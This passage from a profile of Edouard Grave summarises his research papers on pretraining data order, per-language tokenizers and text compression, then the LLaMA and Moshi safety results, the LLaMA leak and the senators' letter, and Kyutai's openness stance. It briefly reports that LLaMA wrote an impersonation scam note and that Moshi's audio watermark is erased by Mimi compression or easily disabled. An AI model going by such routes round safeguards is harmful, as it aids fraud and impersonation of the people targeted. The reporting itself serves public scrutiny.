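Grave had already worked on outdated knowledge twice, by swapping the document collection in Atlas and by editing a model's parameters with Apple's researchers. He is the last of five authors on *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026), which investigates pretraining as a possible cause. Developers normally shuffle web pages from different years together, and the resulting models often know more about the world as it was several years before their data ends than about the latest year.

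The project, Kairos, compares two models with 6 billion parameters, each trained on 2.5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. One trained on pages in date order from 2018 to 2025, with about 315 billion tokens per year. After each year's data, the team branched off a copy and completed its training, which gave them eight models with different cut-off dates. The other trained on shuffled pages from 2020 to 2024.

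To test them, they used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to write 7,167 questions about things that changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. One question is who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year. The answer is James Borrego for 2019 and Charles Lee for 2024. In the main test, the model ranks four possible answers. The wrong ones come from neighbouring years where possible, so the model has to connect each coach with the right year, not just know who has coached the team.

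The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 but fell almost to chance, about 25 percent, on questions about 2024, where the date-ordered model scored 38.6 percent. The date-ordered model also beat larger open-weight models on questions about 2023 and later. On general tests of language and knowledge, it trailed the shuffled model for much of training but caught up by the end.

The cost was some forgetting of older facts. The final model scored only 32.4 percent on questions about 2020. Fabre and colleagues tried two remedies:

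- They averaged the parameters of the yearly models, as Kyutai had done with specialised models for Helium 1. Every mixture they tried scored lower than the final model on every year from 2018 to 2025. An equal mixture got 23.7 percent on 2025, compared with 38.3 for the final model.
- They mixed filtered pages from 2020 into the last stage of training. This slightly improved the ranking of older answers but lowered scores on 2021 to 2025, and it did not help when the model had to write the answer itself.

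Fabre and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. They had trained the shuffled model before the project began, so the two models' training data cover different years. They limited the comparison to questions up to 2024, but only the date-ordered model trained on pages from 2025, which also mention events of 2024. This probably inflates its lead on questions about that year. It cannot explain the whole pattern, because the earlier copies also did best on the year just before their data ended.

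The questions are also narrow. About three-quarters of those for 2024 concern sports team membership, awards or head coaches, and all of them involve fairly popular subjects. Even so, when the model had to write its answers to the 2024 questions, it did far better on the best-known subjects, with an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1) of about 0.4 for the most popular tenth and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the less popular half. Training in date order makes a model's knowledge more recent, but the model still learns little about subjects that the web rarely mentions.

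### A tokenizer for each language

The September 2026 tokenizer paper addresses a problem that affects speakers of some languages more than others. A multilingual model normally has one vocabulary for all its languages, and text in a language with few tokens of its own is split into many small pieces. Signe and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of tokens a tokenizer produces by the number from a tokenizer they trained on that language alone, with a vocabulary of 24,000.

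For Telugu, a language of southern India, the ratio for Alibaba's Qwen3 is 6.33. A text that takes 1,000 tokens with the dedicated tokenizer takes about 6,330 with Qwen3's, so a model with a fixed input limit can fit less than a sixth as much Telugu. The slowdown is even greater in a small model. Qwen3's vocabulary has 152,000 tokens, and scoring them all means each step takes about 1.29 times as much computation in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Multiplying 6.33 by 1.29 gives 8.2, which matches the slowdown Signe and colleagues measured. In a model with 30 billion parameters, the larger vocabulary matters much less, and the slowdown is 6.6.

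Their solution is a large shared tokenizer from which a user can extract a small one for any language or combination of languages. This is difficult with byte-pair encoding (BPE), the usual way to build a vocabulary. BPE starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The merges have to run in a fixed order, so if one language's merges are added after another's, the earlier ones can block the later ones. For example, English merges join letters inside the Finnish word "aikaisemmin" ("earlier") so that the Finnish merges can never assemble the whole word, even though it is in the vocabulary.

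Signe and colleagues avoid this by learning the languages one after another:

1. Train an ordinary BPE tokenizer with 24,000 tokens on the first language. This is the start of the shared tokenizer.
2. Cut the next language's text with the shared tokenizer as it stands.
3. Find the most frequent token that the new language's own vocabulary lacks, and the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens.
4. If the token is at least as frequent as the pair, copy it into the language's vocabulary, along with any smaller pieces needed to build it. Otherwise, merge the pair into a new token and add it to both the language's vocabulary and the shared one.
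5. Update the text and the counts, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the language has 24,000 tokens. Then move on to the next language.

Each language's merges are learned from text that the earlier merges have already split, so its tokens can always be built. The Finnish merges, for instance, form "aikaisemmin" by a different route, using the pieces that the English merges leave. Languages also share tokens, so the full vocabulary for 21 European languages has 366,208 tokens instead of the 504,000 that separate vocabularies would need.

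The extracted Telugu tokenizer has a ratio of 1.01, so the text that took 6,330 tokens with Qwen3's tokenizer now takes about 1,010. Most of that improvement comes from giving Telugu enough vocabulary, since an ordinary shared tokenizer with 384,000 tokens, trained on the same 21 languages, did slightly better, at 0.95. With the modular version, though, someone who needs only Telugu can run the model with a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, replacing a conventional vocabulary of 256,000 tokens with one that small removes up to 35 percent of the parameters.

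The model must also learn to work with changing vocabularies. When Signe and colleagues trained it on each language with only that language's tokens, it answered questions as well as a standard model but could barely translate. It scored 1.0 on translation from English to Bulgarian, compared with 26.1 for the standard model, and often wrote in English or a mixture of languages. They fixed this by adding the vocabularies of two other languages, chosen at random but favouring common ones, in half of the training batches, which raised the Bulgarian score to 27.1.

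They tested these trained models only on European languages. For Telugu and five other languages with little training data, they measured text length and processing speed, but their early measurements of the model's answer quality were too noisy to interpret. The method also requires users to know in advance which languages to load.

### ARC-Encoder and recurring colleagues

Long inputs take a lot of computation in any language, especially when a system adds retrieved documents to a question. Pilchen, Grave and Pérez (2025), in *ARC-Encoder*, trained a separate encoder that compresses text by a factor of four or eight, so a document of 1,000 tokens becomes 250 or 125 vectors. These replace the usual token vectors in the language model's input. The language model needs no retraining, and one encoder can serve several models. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*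 in 2026, and Kyutai has used the encoder in MoshiRAG, a version of Moshi that can look up information during a conversation.

In *ARC-Encoders*, Pilchen describes the project as part of a short contract before his doctorate, "under the supervision of Edouard Grave and Patrick Pérez". This is the only documented case of Grave supervising a younger researcher at Kyutai. Pilchen later co-wrote the Kairos and tokenizer papers with Franck Signe Talla, who is listed as Franck Signe on the second. Grave is the last author of both, but that does not establish that he formally supervises either man's doctoral work.

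Pérez also co-wrote the Moshi and Kairos papers. Hervé Jégou, who had worked with Grave at Facebook, co-wrote those on Moshi and neutral residues.

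## What is on record of his views on openness and AI risk?

Grave has made no known public statement on AI risk, regulation or alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), in English or French. Kyutai's launch press release quotes Xavier Niel, Rodolphe Saadé and Patrick Pérez, but not him. His account on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, contains uploads but no opinions. It shows that he updated the files of Helium-1 Preview in January 2025, which links him to a model that Kyutai released without naming its authors. It is unclear whether he has signed any open letters on AI.

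The closest thing to a record of his own views is what he has co-written, especially the LLaMA and Moshi papers. Their statements about openness and risk are the shared views of each paper's authors, not his alone.

### LLaMA: reasons for the release

Touvron and colleagues wrote that LLaMA would "help democratize the access and study of LLMs" (large language models), because one version could run on a single GPU. They hoped that sharing the models with researchers would speed up the development of language models and help make them more robust, less toxic and less biased. They also hoped the release would reduce future carbon emissions, since the training was already done. They did not discuss whether faster development might carry risks.

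Grave and his co-authors estimated that training LLaMA-65B used 449 megawatt-hours of electricity. They multiplied the model's GPU-hours by 400 watts per GPU, then added 10 percent for running the data centre. At the average carbon intensity of US electricity, this comes to 173 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. Actual emissions depend on the local grid, but they used the US average for every model so that they could compare them on equal terms. The same method gives 137 tonnes for OPT, an earlier open model with 175 billion parameters.

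Developing all the LLaMA models had a far larger footprint, an estimated 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity and 1,015 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The final training runs of the four models account for only about 30 percent of that. The electricity total may be too low. Touvron and colleagues assumed that 2,048 GPUs were in use for about five months, and by their formula, five months of non-stop use would take nearly 3,300 megawatt-hours.

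### LLaMA: toxicity, bias and false answers

Touvron and colleagues also tested for some of the problems they hoped other researchers would help fix. To measure toxicity, they had each model complete about 100,000 prompts, with and without an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased. An outside tool, Perspective API, scored the results from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). To test for false answers, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit them.

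| Model | Toxicity, no instruction | Toxicity, told to be polite | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.106 | 0.081 | 33% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.104 | 0.095 | 47% |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.107 | 0.087 | 52% |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.128 | 0.141 | 57% |

Touvron and colleagues concluded that toxicity increases with model size, especially when the prompt asks for politeness. But the scores rise clearly only at the largest size. Without the request for politeness, the three smaller models score almost the same, and with it the 33-billion-parameter model scores lower than the 13-billion one. LLaMA-65B, the largest, was more toxic when told to be polite than when not. They described the scores as comparable to published ones, such as 0.087 for Chinchilla, but cautioned that the methods differed.

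Larger LLaMA models were steadily more truthful, and LLaMA-65B scored twice as high as GPT-3's 28 percent. It still answered more than two in five questions untruthfully, and Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that it was likely to make things up.

Touvron and colleagues measured bias with pairs of sentences, one expressing a stereotype and the other its opposite, and recorded how often the model found the stereotype more probable. A model with no preference would score 50. LLaMA-65B averaged 66.6, slightly better than GPT-3 (67.2) and OPT (69.5), but results varied widely by category. LLaMA did much worse than OPT on religion (79.0 against 68.6) and much better on race (57.0 against 68.6). They suspected that the biases came from Common Crawl, despite the filtering.

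A further test checked whether the model relied on stereotypes about jobs. In one example, a nurse tells a patient that "his shift" is about to end, and the model must identify the nurse as the person "his" refers to. LLaMA-65B answered 72.1 percent of the questions with "his", "him" or "he" correctly, but 63.3 percent when the correct answer was a person in a mostly female occupation. For "her" and "she", accuracy fell less, from 78.8 to 75.0 percent, when the correct answer was a person in a mostly male occupation.

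These tests all measure what a model writes when given a standard prompt, not how much it could help someone commit fraud, for instance. Touvron and colleagues called the tests "not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

### The leak and the senators' letter

Meta released LLaMA under a non-commercial licence and gave the weights only to researchers it had approved. Soon afterwards, in March 2023, someone leaked the weights, which spread through the message board 4chan and the file-sharing system BitTorrent, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*.

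In June, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak. Blumenthal and Hawley (2023), the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread and appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. Their main point was that releasing weights is irreversible. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can correct it or block abusers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

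They also argued that LLaMA had few safeguards. When asked to write a note from someone posing as a person's son in need of money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. They reported that LLaMA also gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, whereas LLaMA was a research model trained mainly to continue text. But the complaint largely stands, since Meta released LLaMA without that training. Even if Meta had included it, anyone with the weights could have undone it by training the model further.

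The senators could point only to minor misuse. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had withdrawn Alpaca, a chatbot built on it, after it gave false and troubling answers. The senators expected spam and cybercrime but had not found any. They asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers and letting researchers use it remotely. The letter is about Meta's decisions and does not name Grave or any other author.

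Blumenthal and Hawley also set out much of the case for open models. More people can find and fix a model's flaws if they have the weights, and researchers can run tests that are difficult on closed systems like GPT-4. Open models can also stop a few companies from dominating the field. In VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, experts called the letter a threat to open-source AI, at a time when Congress had made regulating AI a priority. Zuckerberg would not discuss the letter but restated Meta's commitment to basing its AI work on open science.

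These arguments are compatible with the senators' main point. Access to the weights helps people study a model and also makes the release permanent. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous a model like LLaMA was in 2023, and the tests in the LLaMA paper could not show that.

### Moshi: toxicity and copying

Kyutai made Moshi available to everyone from the start. In their paper's safety section, Défossez and colleagues asked whether Moshi produces toxic content, whether it repeats its training data, whether it keeps to its own voice, and whether anyone can tell that a recording came from it.

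Défossez and colleagues tested Moshi for toxicity with ALERT, a benchmark that covers hate, self-harm, weapons, crime, sex and drugs. Moshi scored 83.05 out of 100, where higher is safer. GPT-4 scored 99.18, Llama 2 99.98 and the French company Mistral's model 75.45. They placed Moshi in the middle of the table, which is a little generous because it came eighth out of eleven. Their conclusion that Moshi shows "satisfying levels of safety by not generating toxic content" is also hard to reconcile with that score. They tested only the words, so a hostile or mocking tone of voice would not count. They acknowledged this and noted that research on the safety of audio models was far behind research on text.

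A speech model can copy a person's voice or a background tune as well as their words. To test for this, Défossez and colleagues took the 16-second clip that occurred most often in the training data and counted how often the model reproduced it exactly in 100,000 attempts. Before any finetuning, and at the usual settings, it did so in 0.13 to 0.19 percent of attempts. When they gave it the first three seconds, it completed the clip at least 98 percent of the time. After they removed frequently repeated clips from the training data, the model never reproduced the clip, even when given the first three seconds.

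This is strong evidence that removing duplicates works for the worst case, though it doesn't show how often the model repeats rarer clips. Finetuning the model for conversation also stopped the copying, but Défossez and colleagues warned that others could override that finetuning. In a footnote, they wrote that there is "currently no way to fully prevent these issues" and that part of the question is how governments regulate generative AI. This is the closest Grave comes to a published comment on regulation, and it doesn't specify what the rules should be.

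### Moshi: voices and watermarks

To check whether Moshi might start to imitate the person it is talking to, the team generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a synthetic speaker. A speaker-recognition model then compared each segment of Moshi's speech with an early sample of each voice. In 98.7 percent of segments, Moshi's voice was closer to its own sample than to the other speaker's, and the rate did not fall as conversations went on. The team credited this to using a single voice for Moshi during instruction training. They were testing for accidental imitation and did not report trying to make Moshi copy a voice on purpose.

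The results on watermarking were largely negative. A watermark is a hidden signal that lets software recognise AI-generated audio. Défossez and colleagues first tried Audioseal, an existing tool that adds an inaudible mark to finished audio. The table shows its average detection score, which should be close to 1 for marked audio and close to 0 for unmarked audio.

| Recording | 10 seconds | 1 minute |
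|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Watermark, audio unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Watermark, then added noise | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Watermark, then compression with another program | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Watermark, then compression with Mimi | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Compressing the audio with Mimi, the program that turns sound into tokens for Moshi, erases the watermark completely. Kyutai released Mimi along with Moshi, so anyone who has the model also has a tool that removes the watermark.

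They then considered a method from text generation, which builds the mark into the choice of tokens. At each step, the program uses the preceding tokens to pick a set of favoured next tokens and makes the model slightly more likely to choose them. A detector checks whether favoured tokens appear more often than expected by chance. For speech, the detector must first turn the sound back into tokens, and it often gets different ones. Even with unaltered audio, only 77 percent of Mimi's most stable tokens were recovered correctly, and for some of the others it was under 30 percent. If errors were independent, a run of four of the most stable tokens would be recovered intact only about a third of the time. Shifting the recording by 40 milliseconds cut the recovery rate for the most stable tokens from 77 percent to 48.

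Défossez and colleagues suggested several remedies, such as marking only the most stable tokens or training Mimi to give more consistent results. They also pointed out that users of an open model can switch its watermark off, as they could with the image generator Stable Diffusion by changing one line of code. Putting the watermark in the training data might get around this problem, because the model would learn to reproduce it.

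### Kyutai's position

Kyutai and its chief executive have been much more outspoken about openness than Grave has. In its 2023 launch post, bylined "Kyutai Team", the laboratory described its mission as AI research "that benefits to all via open science" and promised to share the models, code and technical details of every project. By August 2026, its website said the mission was to "build and democratize artificial general intelligence through open science". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The launch post had mentioned only "general-purpose models", so the goal has become more ambitious, at least in its wording. The new mission statement does not address the risks of such a system.

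At a city hearing in September 2024, the day after Moshi's open release, Pérez told councillors that large models were unreliable and used a lot of energy, that people could use fake content to impersonate others, and that society was coming to depend on the few companies able to build such models (Ville de Paris, *Audition #20 La recherche sur l'IA a Paris*, 2024). He called the free release of the laboratory's work non-negotiable. He also said that some researchers had left American technology companies because those companies were restricting what they could publish. He did not name the researchers, so this doesn't show why Grave left Meta or Apple.

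At the same hearing, Pérez said that people could use Moshi for research, products or services. But the model's page on Hugging Face, *moshika-pytorch-bf16*, describes Moshi as "for research only", advises against using it for professional work and rules out impersonation. In practice, Kyutai cannot enforce this advice on people who run the model on their own computers.

Kyutai publishes safety tests and warnings for individual models, such as Moshi. Its launch press release included reliability, interpretation and evaluation in its research agenda. But none of the 27 posts on Kyutai's *Blog* from November 2023 to July 2026 has a title about AI risk, alignment or regulation. In its July 2024 announcement of Moshi, Kyutai (2024) promised to share the code and weights and did not mention misuse.

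Kyutai has withheld part of a model at least once. When it released a text-to-speech model in July 2025, Kyutai (2025) left out the component that copies a voice from a ten-second sample, "to prevent abuse", and offered ready-made voices instead. In January 2026 it released a smaller model, Pocket TTS, with voice cloning included.
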